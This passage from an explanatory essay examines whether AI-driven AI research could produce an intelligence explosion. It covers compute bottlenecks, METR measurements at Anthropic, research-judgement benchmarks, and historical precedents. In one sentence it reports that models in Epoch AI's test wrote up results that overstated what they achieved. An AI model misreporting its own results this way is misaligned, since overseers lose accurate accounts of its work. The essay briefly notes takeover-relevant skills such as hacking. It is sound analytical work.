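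They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, on the theory that a company needs to run tests on models close in size to its best one. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing halves and the best model needs eight times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs four times as much. Companies' growing spending on computing therefore looks like a switch to a cheaper input in the first version, and like paying more for something they need in the second.

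Neither result deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the error would affect the results little. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because assuming a constant fraction implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

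Those who expect an explosion have several replies. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers learn to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the company uses the same efficiency gains to build a better top model, and experiments near that level need as much compute as ever. But a company could keep its top model at the same level for a while. Each doubling of efficiency would then double both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, and the condition for an explosion would again be r above 1, whatever the value of σ. However, experiments on models at last year's level might not show what would improve a much better one.

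Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, a fixed reduction lowers the computing power needed for each experiment only once. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers might manage this, and would also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and favour work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts and tools.

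A bottleneck could also allow a large burst of progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula with σ at about 0.83, which counts as a bottleneck. In that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a month would bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The pace could go no higher, and it would drop as ideas got harder to find. The loop would therefore not sustain itself, though people living through that month might not notice the difference.

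Experiments inside AI companies could answer much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### Shortages of human judgement

Labour can also be a bottleneck if AI is good at carrying out research but poor at deciding what to try. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept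 finding improvements.

Once agents stop finding improvements, extra spending on them adds almost nothing, so a million copies would do little better than a few. The test used one agent run on one problem, and it only shows a limit on adding copies of the same AI. A more capable model might start finding improvements again.

### Gains that need bigger computers

Some past software gains may have depended in a more basic way on growth in computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Changes that work at any size contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the 11 years, which is the source of the 0.09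 in the table of Tadepalli's inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean. Let T be computing power and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability is T multiplied by whichever of the two is smaller. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until someone builds a bigger computer. Under these conditions, even a working loop of AI-driven research would produce better algorithms that couldn't be put to use without more chips.

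They reply that companies expected bigger computers every year, so researchers looked for methods that work well on bigger computers and had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount of hardware. AIs facing a long chip shortage would have a strong reason to look for these. Academic researchers with small budgets already do some of this work, but so few people have tried that we don't know whether enough such methods exist.

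AI companies now train on enormous computers, so they keep the gains from methods that work only at large scale. But the finding makes the past rate of progress a less reliable guide to progress after the computers stop growing. If only the gains that work at any size continued, r would be about 0.1 and the loop would die out almost immediately.

### Progress that comes from data

Much of what economists count as better algorithms may have been better data. Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain most software progress. A model trained on carefully chosen text learns more from the same amount of computing, and the statistics count this as a gain in efficiency even though no one has invented a better algorithm.

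Whether AI could keep producing such gains depends on the kind of data. A company can thoroughly clear duplicates and rubbish from web pages only once. Practice problems for training a model after its first phase are more promising, because AI can write new ones, along with programs that check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help design the simulated environments in which models practise. They think data could be a bottleneck but that automation might ease it, at least where a program can check whether an answer is good.

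Data about how the outside world responds is harder to generate than data an AI can check by itself. An AI can generate a million algebra problems overnight and check every answer, but it can't determine by computation alone which of a million business plans would have made money.

### An explosion in checkable work only

For the loop to accelerate, AI only has to get better at improving AI, which is a much narrower skill than being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capability, which feeds back into better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which matters for the rest of the economy. Broad capability speeds up as well only if better algorithms keep raising it, which might not happen if it depends on scarce data.

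They think an acceleration in narrow capability is the more likely of the two in the near term. It would show up in work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and games, and possibly in parts of chemistry. An AI might halve the cost of training its successor every month and solve famous mathematical problems, but get only slightly better each year at running a hospital.

Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did much less to correct errors in meaning. An earlier study found that models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Most newer self-improving systems rely on an external check, such as running the code.

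Even in the narrow loop, progress may come in spurts, since AI will be better at improving some parts of its own training than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much computing power as before. Someone who measured only the improved step would see what looks like an explosion. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

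A narrow acceleration would not by itself be a FOOM, since the AI would be far ahead of people at some things and behind them at others. It would still be dangerous if the skills whose results are easy to check were the ones that matter in a conflict. Breaking into computers is an example, since an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked.

Progress on benchmarks could also spill over to other skills. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while working to improve benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. AI would then learn much faster the skills that are slow to acquire because data is scarce. Some delay would remain because the AI would still have to wait for results, as in a drug trial.

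## How much AI research AI systems do in 2026

Programming is the part of AI research that computers can check most easily, and AI now does most of it at the leading companies. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

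Both figures can be right, because code is only one input to research and much of the extra code may be worth little.

### What the companies disclose

An engineer who once wrote a 50-line script to answer a question may now accept a 500-line script from Claude that includes unnecessary charts, so the amount of code rises tenfold while the engineer learns the same thing. Line counts also don't measure who decided what to build. At Anthropic, engineers still make most of those decisions, and they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

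Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to research itself. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating. The share would be too high if they counted a project as led by Claude whenever Claude wrote the plan, even if a person had chosen the goal and rejected earlier plans. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of the same projects.

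OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it could still be small, since a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent is also 100-fold. The figure measures how much computing power OpenAI uses for AI labour, not how much that labour accomplishes. But the same chips could have run experiments, so OpenAI presumably thought the coding was worth more.

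According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" in *When AI builds itself* for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The AI research that AI systems do in 2026 falls well short of that. By Forethought's much wider definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago.

### Time horizons

Company disclosures mostly count how much AI is used. METR's time horizons measure how difficult a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

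1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

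The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

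The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Another year at that pace would bring the horizon to 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

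Long horizons are hard to measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had only guessed how long people would take. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, which is one reason the November update needed harder ones.

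The human times are also longer than they would be in a real job, because METR's testers start each task with about as much context as a new contractor. Someone who already knew the code might finish a 27-hour task much sooner. Real work is messier than the tests. When METR judged the overall quality of an AI's work instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

A self-sustaining loop would keep shortening the doubling time. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is shorter than the 4.3 months (131 days) that METR had found for the period since 2023, but the change in tasks could explain a difference that small.

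### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR looked directly for this kind of acceleration in a study of Anthropic, which the news site Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. METR concluded that the models' ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

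The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested, as one possible explanation, that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

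Outsiders can't easily check the result because it relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress, with the Mythos model, and an unchanged pace otherwise. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

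METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather keep AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI.

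The evidence behind METR's attribution to AI is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Mowshowitz, METR reported no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted this analysis too. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, though METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's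 early warning threshold.

### From faster work to faster progress

A claim that AI makes some task ten times faster says little about research as a whole until one knows how much of the work that task was. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 40 per cent unchanged. A project that took 100 hours now takes 6 + 40 = 46, so the whole goes 2.2 times faster. In general, the speed-up of the whole is

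S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Speeding up the same 60 per cent of the work even further soon brings little benefit. If AI did that work instantly, the whole project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Keeping it at ten times its old speed and doing half of the remaining work twice as fast would help more. The 100-hour project would then take 6 + 10 + 20 = 36 hours, a speed-up of 2.8.

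People often mistakenly measure f after the speed-up. In the example, the work AI helps with then takes 6 of the 46 hours, or 13 per cent. Putting 13 per cent into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.13 instead of 2.2.

The formula also assumes that people do the same work as before, but they also use AI for tasks they would once have skipped. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A researcher who makes ten versions of a chart in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but may learn no more from the ten than from one.

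Progress in AI depends on chips as well as research labour, so speeding up all the labour speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If better software and more training compute each supply half of the growth in capability, then doubling that growth while compute grows as before requires software to contribute three times as much. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

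Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to become four to nine times as productive to double or triple the pace of progress. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

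The match is less impressive than it looks. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, labour would have to become 8 to 27 times as productive, even before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Self-reports are also unreliable, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows.

In the example, AI does 60 per cent of the work at ten times the speed, which makes research labour 2.2 times as productive. By Cotra's reasoning, software progress then speeds up by the square root of that, or about 1.5 times, and capability grows about 1.24 times as fast. Doubling the rate of capability growth therefore requires a much larger gain in productivity. By Amdahl's law, labour can become ten times as productive only if AI speeds up at least 90 per cent of the work. If AI had sped up only the 26 per cent that Claude led, labour could have become at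 most 1.35 times as productive. So if Cotra's figure of ten is about right, Claude must also have been greatly speeding up work that people led.

The table compares the figures. They have different starting points, so the ratios between them are only rough.

| What increased | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer at Anthropic | Over 45 | 2024 |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, by their own account | About 12 | Working without AI |
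| Speed of technical workers, by their own account | 3 | Working without AI |
| Value of technical workers' output, by their own account | 1.4 to 2 | Working without AI |
| Pace of capability progress at Anthropic | About 2 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

### Why trials have become difficult

A randomised trial does not rely on self-reports, and METR started one in August 2025 to compare developers working with and without AI. In February 2026 it judged the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

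METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than a survey, but it concerns one task with a clear score, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

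### Tests of research judgement

Fast research depends on choosing good experiments as well as programming quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose experiments well, using eight new, open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total.

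Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 could reach the same scores with less than half the experimental compute (2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. This is a strong result, but the 24 experts were spread over eight problems, so Opus 5.5 was typically competing with the best of about three people. The result matters for the argument about bottlenecks because an AI that learns as much from half the experiments needs only half the chips.

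TasteVal found that the efficiency of the leading models, measured by compute, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after years of doubling every 14 months. The doubling time was still 14.6 months when measured by final scores. These results can both be true if extra experiments bring small gains. Suppose an expert scores 50 and would need twice the compute to reach 55. A model that reaches 55 with the original budget counts as twice as efficient, although its score is only 10 per cent higher.

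The experts and the AI also started from problems that someone else had chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to choosing a problem, by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for agreement between people. Agreement is an imperfect measure of judgement, since a proposal that experts dislike may turn out well. But METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

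AI did worse still when it had to produce a new idea or a complete piece of research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

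*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a small sample, and researchers may judge work that competes with their own strictly. The study is also from July, and at the pace METR measured, time horizons more than double in the five months to December.

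AI may do best when it can tell whether it is making progress, which would explain the contrast with TasteVal. On a fixed task, a score after each experiment shows whether the last change helped. An open question has no such score until someone decides what counts as a good answer, and the agents in the Kirgis study had to decide that themselves. Even with a score, repeated small improvements may never lead to a new kind of method, which could explain the poor results in Epoch AI's test.

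Training has probably widened this gap. Developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures, which focus on programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, though it had too little data to be confident.

Inside a company, people can supply the judgement that AI lacks. One researcher might choose ten questions, have agents run all the experiments, and discard the eight results that don't hold up. AI can greatly speed up that researcher's work even if it would fail at the whole job alone. But as AI gets faster, the human steps take up a growing share of each project's time. Unless AI also gets better at choosing questions and judging results, the time people spend on those steps limits the overall speed-up, as Amdahl's law describes.

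### What would show the loop closing

Several common observations are easy to mistake for a self-sustaining loop.

| Observation | Why the loop may still be open |
|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all of a company's code | People may still choose what to build and which results to trust |
| Time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate | More chips and more human researchers could produce the same trend |
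| An AI improves its own tools or instructions | The gains may run out after a few rounds |
| Models improve twice as fast as before | AI may have sped up research once, with no further acceleration |
| AI does all the research | Ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI improves |

The fourth row applies to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. Crossing the threshold would be a serious warning, but it would show only that progress is fast, since a feedback loop that later dies out could cross it too.

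Repeated acceleration would be much better evidence. One version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use assumes that AI was speeding up progress 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. Two uncertain estimates six months apart can't establish repeated acceleration. But if the figure reached 3 in May 2027 and 6 by that November, while chips and staff grew no faster than before, a one-time gain could not explain the increase.

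Researchers could also test whether AI is getting better at making improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that a system can keep producing better agents without getting any better at improving them. They call the part that proposes, tests and selects changes the *improver*. To compare two improvers, a company could give one from March and one from September the same starting model, chips and amount of time. If September's improver produced larger gains, and its successor produced larger gains again, improvements would be leading to larger improvements. If the gains stayed the same, they would be coming from a procedure that wasn't itself improving, however good the resulting agents were.

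In the NanoGPT test, agents stalled while people kept finding improvements. A company could test how much its own AI research depends on people by taking its researchers off one project for three months. If the agents matched the project's earlier rate of progress, chose their own questions, and produced results that outside experts accepted, the need for human judgement would no longer be limiting how fast AI can improve AI.

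Companies already hold much of the data needed to follow these changes. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. AI's share of advances would be more useful to know than its share of code. If AI wrote 95 per cent of the code but produced only two of a year's twenty most valuable advances, people would still have made most of the progress.

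## What evolution, games and past technologies suggest

Data from AI companies describe the methods those companies use now. A new kind of algorithm could abruptly change the returns to research, and a growth model fitted to the old methods would not predict the change. Precedents from evolution, games and past technologies are less precise, but they include cases where something new appeared.

### From ape to human

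People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy. Yudkowsky based much of his 2013 case for an intelligence explosion on how little evolution had to change the brain to produce that difference.

Yudkowsky began with brain size. Modern humans evolved from Australopithecus, an early hominid, without their brains growing a hundredfold. He took this as evidence against the view that AI will need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in ability. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough, it would probably have taken much less than five million years. He concluded that most of the improvement came from better algorithms in the brain.

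He also considered the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and use less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have increased the benefit of extra brain tissue.

The pace of change suggested the same conclusion. Australopithecus took about 3.2 million years to become Homo erectus, which took another 1.8 million to become Homo sapiens. If each step had been ten times harder than the last, the second would have taken far longer than the first. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the three named fossils might not mark equal steps, but he thought brain sizes, tools and campfires all suggested steady or slightly accelerating progress.

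To apply this to AI, he imagined a mind that improves itself, so that the effort grows as the mind does. Suppose its ability A rises as W^n, where W is the total work put into improving it, and the mind does that work at a rate proportional to A. Then A follows the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 2 − 1/n. If n is 1, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If n is 1.2, p is about 1.17 and growth is faster than exponential. If n is 0.5, p is 0 and the mind gains the same amount of ability every year.

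A straight line in the fossil record therefore puts the self-improvement loop at the boundary between fizzling out and accelerating. Yudkowsky also thought that selection for intelligence had probably become stronger as hominids competed more with their brains. Stronger selection could make the line slightly steeper even if the returns didn't rise. The fossils are evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but they can't show that self-improvement would accelerate.

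Hindsight may also make the climb look easier than it was. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is there to count the failure.

### How much of the gap is culture?

Hanson attributed much of the difference between people and chimpanzees to culture. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent the wheel. Once human ancestors could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated for thousands of years while their brains hardly changed. On this view, the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain that an AI already learning from human writing can't repeat.

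Yudkowsky considered this objection. If a civilisation's power depends on how well its members can add to each other's thinking, he reasoned, going from no sharing to 1 per cent of perfect sharing might matter far more than going from 1 to 99 per cent. But that would make it odd that the printing press, which only improved on writing, seems to have led to such large gains. He also doubted that culture would be enough without better brains. Some people never understand linear algebra, and chimpanzees probably never would even if they could transfer skills directly to one another.

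He was willing to believe that humans had crossed an important threshold, but not that such a young species was already 99 per cent of the way over it. AI supports his view in one respect, because a company can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, in far less time than it takes to educate a person. But if culture accounts for most of the Moon landing, a better brain achieves far less by itself than the landing suggests.

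The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a more gradual takeoff, raised a different objection. Evolution selected apes for surviving and having offspring, not for inventing technology, which may be why the abilities behind technology seemed to arrive suddenly. AI developers want useful work from every model, so they should find the easy improvements early instead of leaving them all for one jump.

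This weakens the case for a sudden leap but strengthens the case that ability beyond the human level is possible. If natural selection produced scientists as a by-product, researchers who aim directly at scientific ability should be able to do better.

Human evolution is good evidence that gains in ability need not become prohibitively difficult near the human level. But it doesn't help much in predicting how fast AI could improve, because hominids evolved over a few hundred thousand generations and could not redesign their own brains.

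### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, went through the human range much faster. In 2017 it learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it was better than any person. A single neural network, trained on the results of these games, chose its moves and judged positions.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the program, and got a stronger player. In about two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to being far stronger than any professional. He had expected such speed to come mainly from AI improving itself, but people achieved something similar just by finding a better design.

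Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, powerful tools for decades. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon run the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and expected broadly capable AI to need a complicated combination of very many. Discussing an earlier Go program in *How Different AGI Software*, he had argued that one invention can transform a single product but rarely makes much difference to a whole nation, and that human-level AI would need a range of skills more like a nation's.

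Hanson suggested using a dataset of software innovations to test whether any kind of AI improves in unusually large and general leaps. A commenter under his post offered an example from Arimaa, a board game that had been harder for computers than for people. The program that beat the human champions had gained about 400 rating points over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest were small. This pattern fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a single breakthrough, but it comes from only one game.

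AlphaGo Zero's three days of training also understate the work needed to surpass humans. According to a detailed comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, the program rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computing power as by hour 15. However, a single training run can make the human range look narrower than it is, because a developer with less computing power would have chosen a smaller network and trained it differently. The commenter estimates that, with those adjustments, getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If a developer's computing power triples every year, that increase takes three to five years.

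Both figures matter for FOOM because a company with spare chips and a finished method could cross the human range in one training run, while a company still buying chips and working out the method would probably build several weaker systems first.

Go is also unusually easy to practise because the rules never change, a computer can play millions of games, and every game has a clear result. Progress was harder in the video game StarCraft II. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's AlphaStar studied about 18 years of human games and then played itself for 13,300 years of game time to reach the top league. A person can become competitive in less than a year.

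A later program, EfficientZero V2, beat the human average across a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each. But in one of them, the detective game Private Eye, it scored 100 points, compared with roughly 70,000 for a person. Rewards in that game are rare, and players must explore for a long time to find them.

AlphaGo Zero is therefore a reason to expect very fast gains in skills that an AI can practise and check by itself, including some needed for AI research. We can infer little from it about skills that depend on slow feedback from the world. We can also infer almost nothing about whether self-improvement can sustain itself, because AlphaGo Zero got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs.

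### Farms, factories and doubling times

Hanson looks for precedents in the growth of the whole economy. He divides human history into *growth modes*, long periods of roughly steady exponential growth separated by sudden increases in the rate. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution.

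Farming thus made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. If AI brought another increase of between 67 and 250 times, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson's forecasts of the doubling time with machine intelligence have ranged more widely, from a week to a year.

The pattern suggests that growth can greatly exceed what people are used to. A farmer in 1700 who studied the previous five thousand years would have found no sign that an economy could double in 15 years. But two increases are very few to extrapolate from, the figures for prehistory are educated guesses, and the pattern doesn't show that AI will cause the next increase. Industry also took generations to spread, and Hanson's modes describe an entire economy, not one AI getting far ahead of everyone else.

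Yudkowsky thought that such comparisons left out the most important change. He argued that an AI could redesign its own mind, which the inventors of farming and science could not do, so its growth should be faster than anything in economic history. This is a reason not to treat past growth rates as a limit, but it also means we can't use them to predict how fast the new growth would be.

### Thorstad's case for scepticism

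In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from history. He argues that rapid growth usually slows down, and that believers in an intelligence explosion have given too little reason to expect an exception. In 1960, a model of accelerating population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population did grow quickly, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But in 2026 it is a little over 8 billion, and forecasters expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

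The singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad disputes, holds that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that it isn't enough for the laws of physics to allow it.

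He adds that good ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

The chip example supports his conclusion less than it seems to. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings, and chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Dividing the second number by the first, as economists do to estimate the returns ratio r for AI software, gives about 5, far above the 1 that a self-sustaining loop needs. This shows that progress can sustain itself even as research gets much harder, if each improvement adds enough new research labour. It doesn't make a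 FOOM in hardware likely, though, since every round of improvement would need new factories. The drug figures are less favourable to a self-sustaining loop, although better drugs don't produce more drug researchers.

Thorstad also answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 gave one of the most careful arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument depends on his *proportionality thesis*, which says that within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If this holds at every step, a machine slightly above the human level can start a series of machines, each designing the next, that ends as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference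 in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important.

Thorstad replies that Chalmers has to show that fast early growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, even though ideas usually get harder to find. A small change to the thesis can prevent this. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent. After 73 rounds, intelligence has risen 1,000-fold. Now suppose each percentage gain is slightly smaller than the last, falling from 10 per cent to 9.5, then about 9.0, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about sevenfold, however many rounds there are. We can't tell which of these cases would hold by comparing Turing with an average person.

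This is a good objection to anyone who treats an intelligence explosion as the natural result of building a clever machine. However, Thorstad says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and his argument doesn't establish that. It shows that the hypothesis lacks support, which justifies a low probability only for people who already found it implausible. He also argues against a stronger claim than FOOM requires, since an AI might be able to overpower everyone else long before it exceeded people as far as people exceed mice.

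### A brain-like design

All these precedents could mislead if the next important kind of AI works differently from the present one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually find a more brain-like design that can. In 2025 he guessed that this would take 5 to 25 years.

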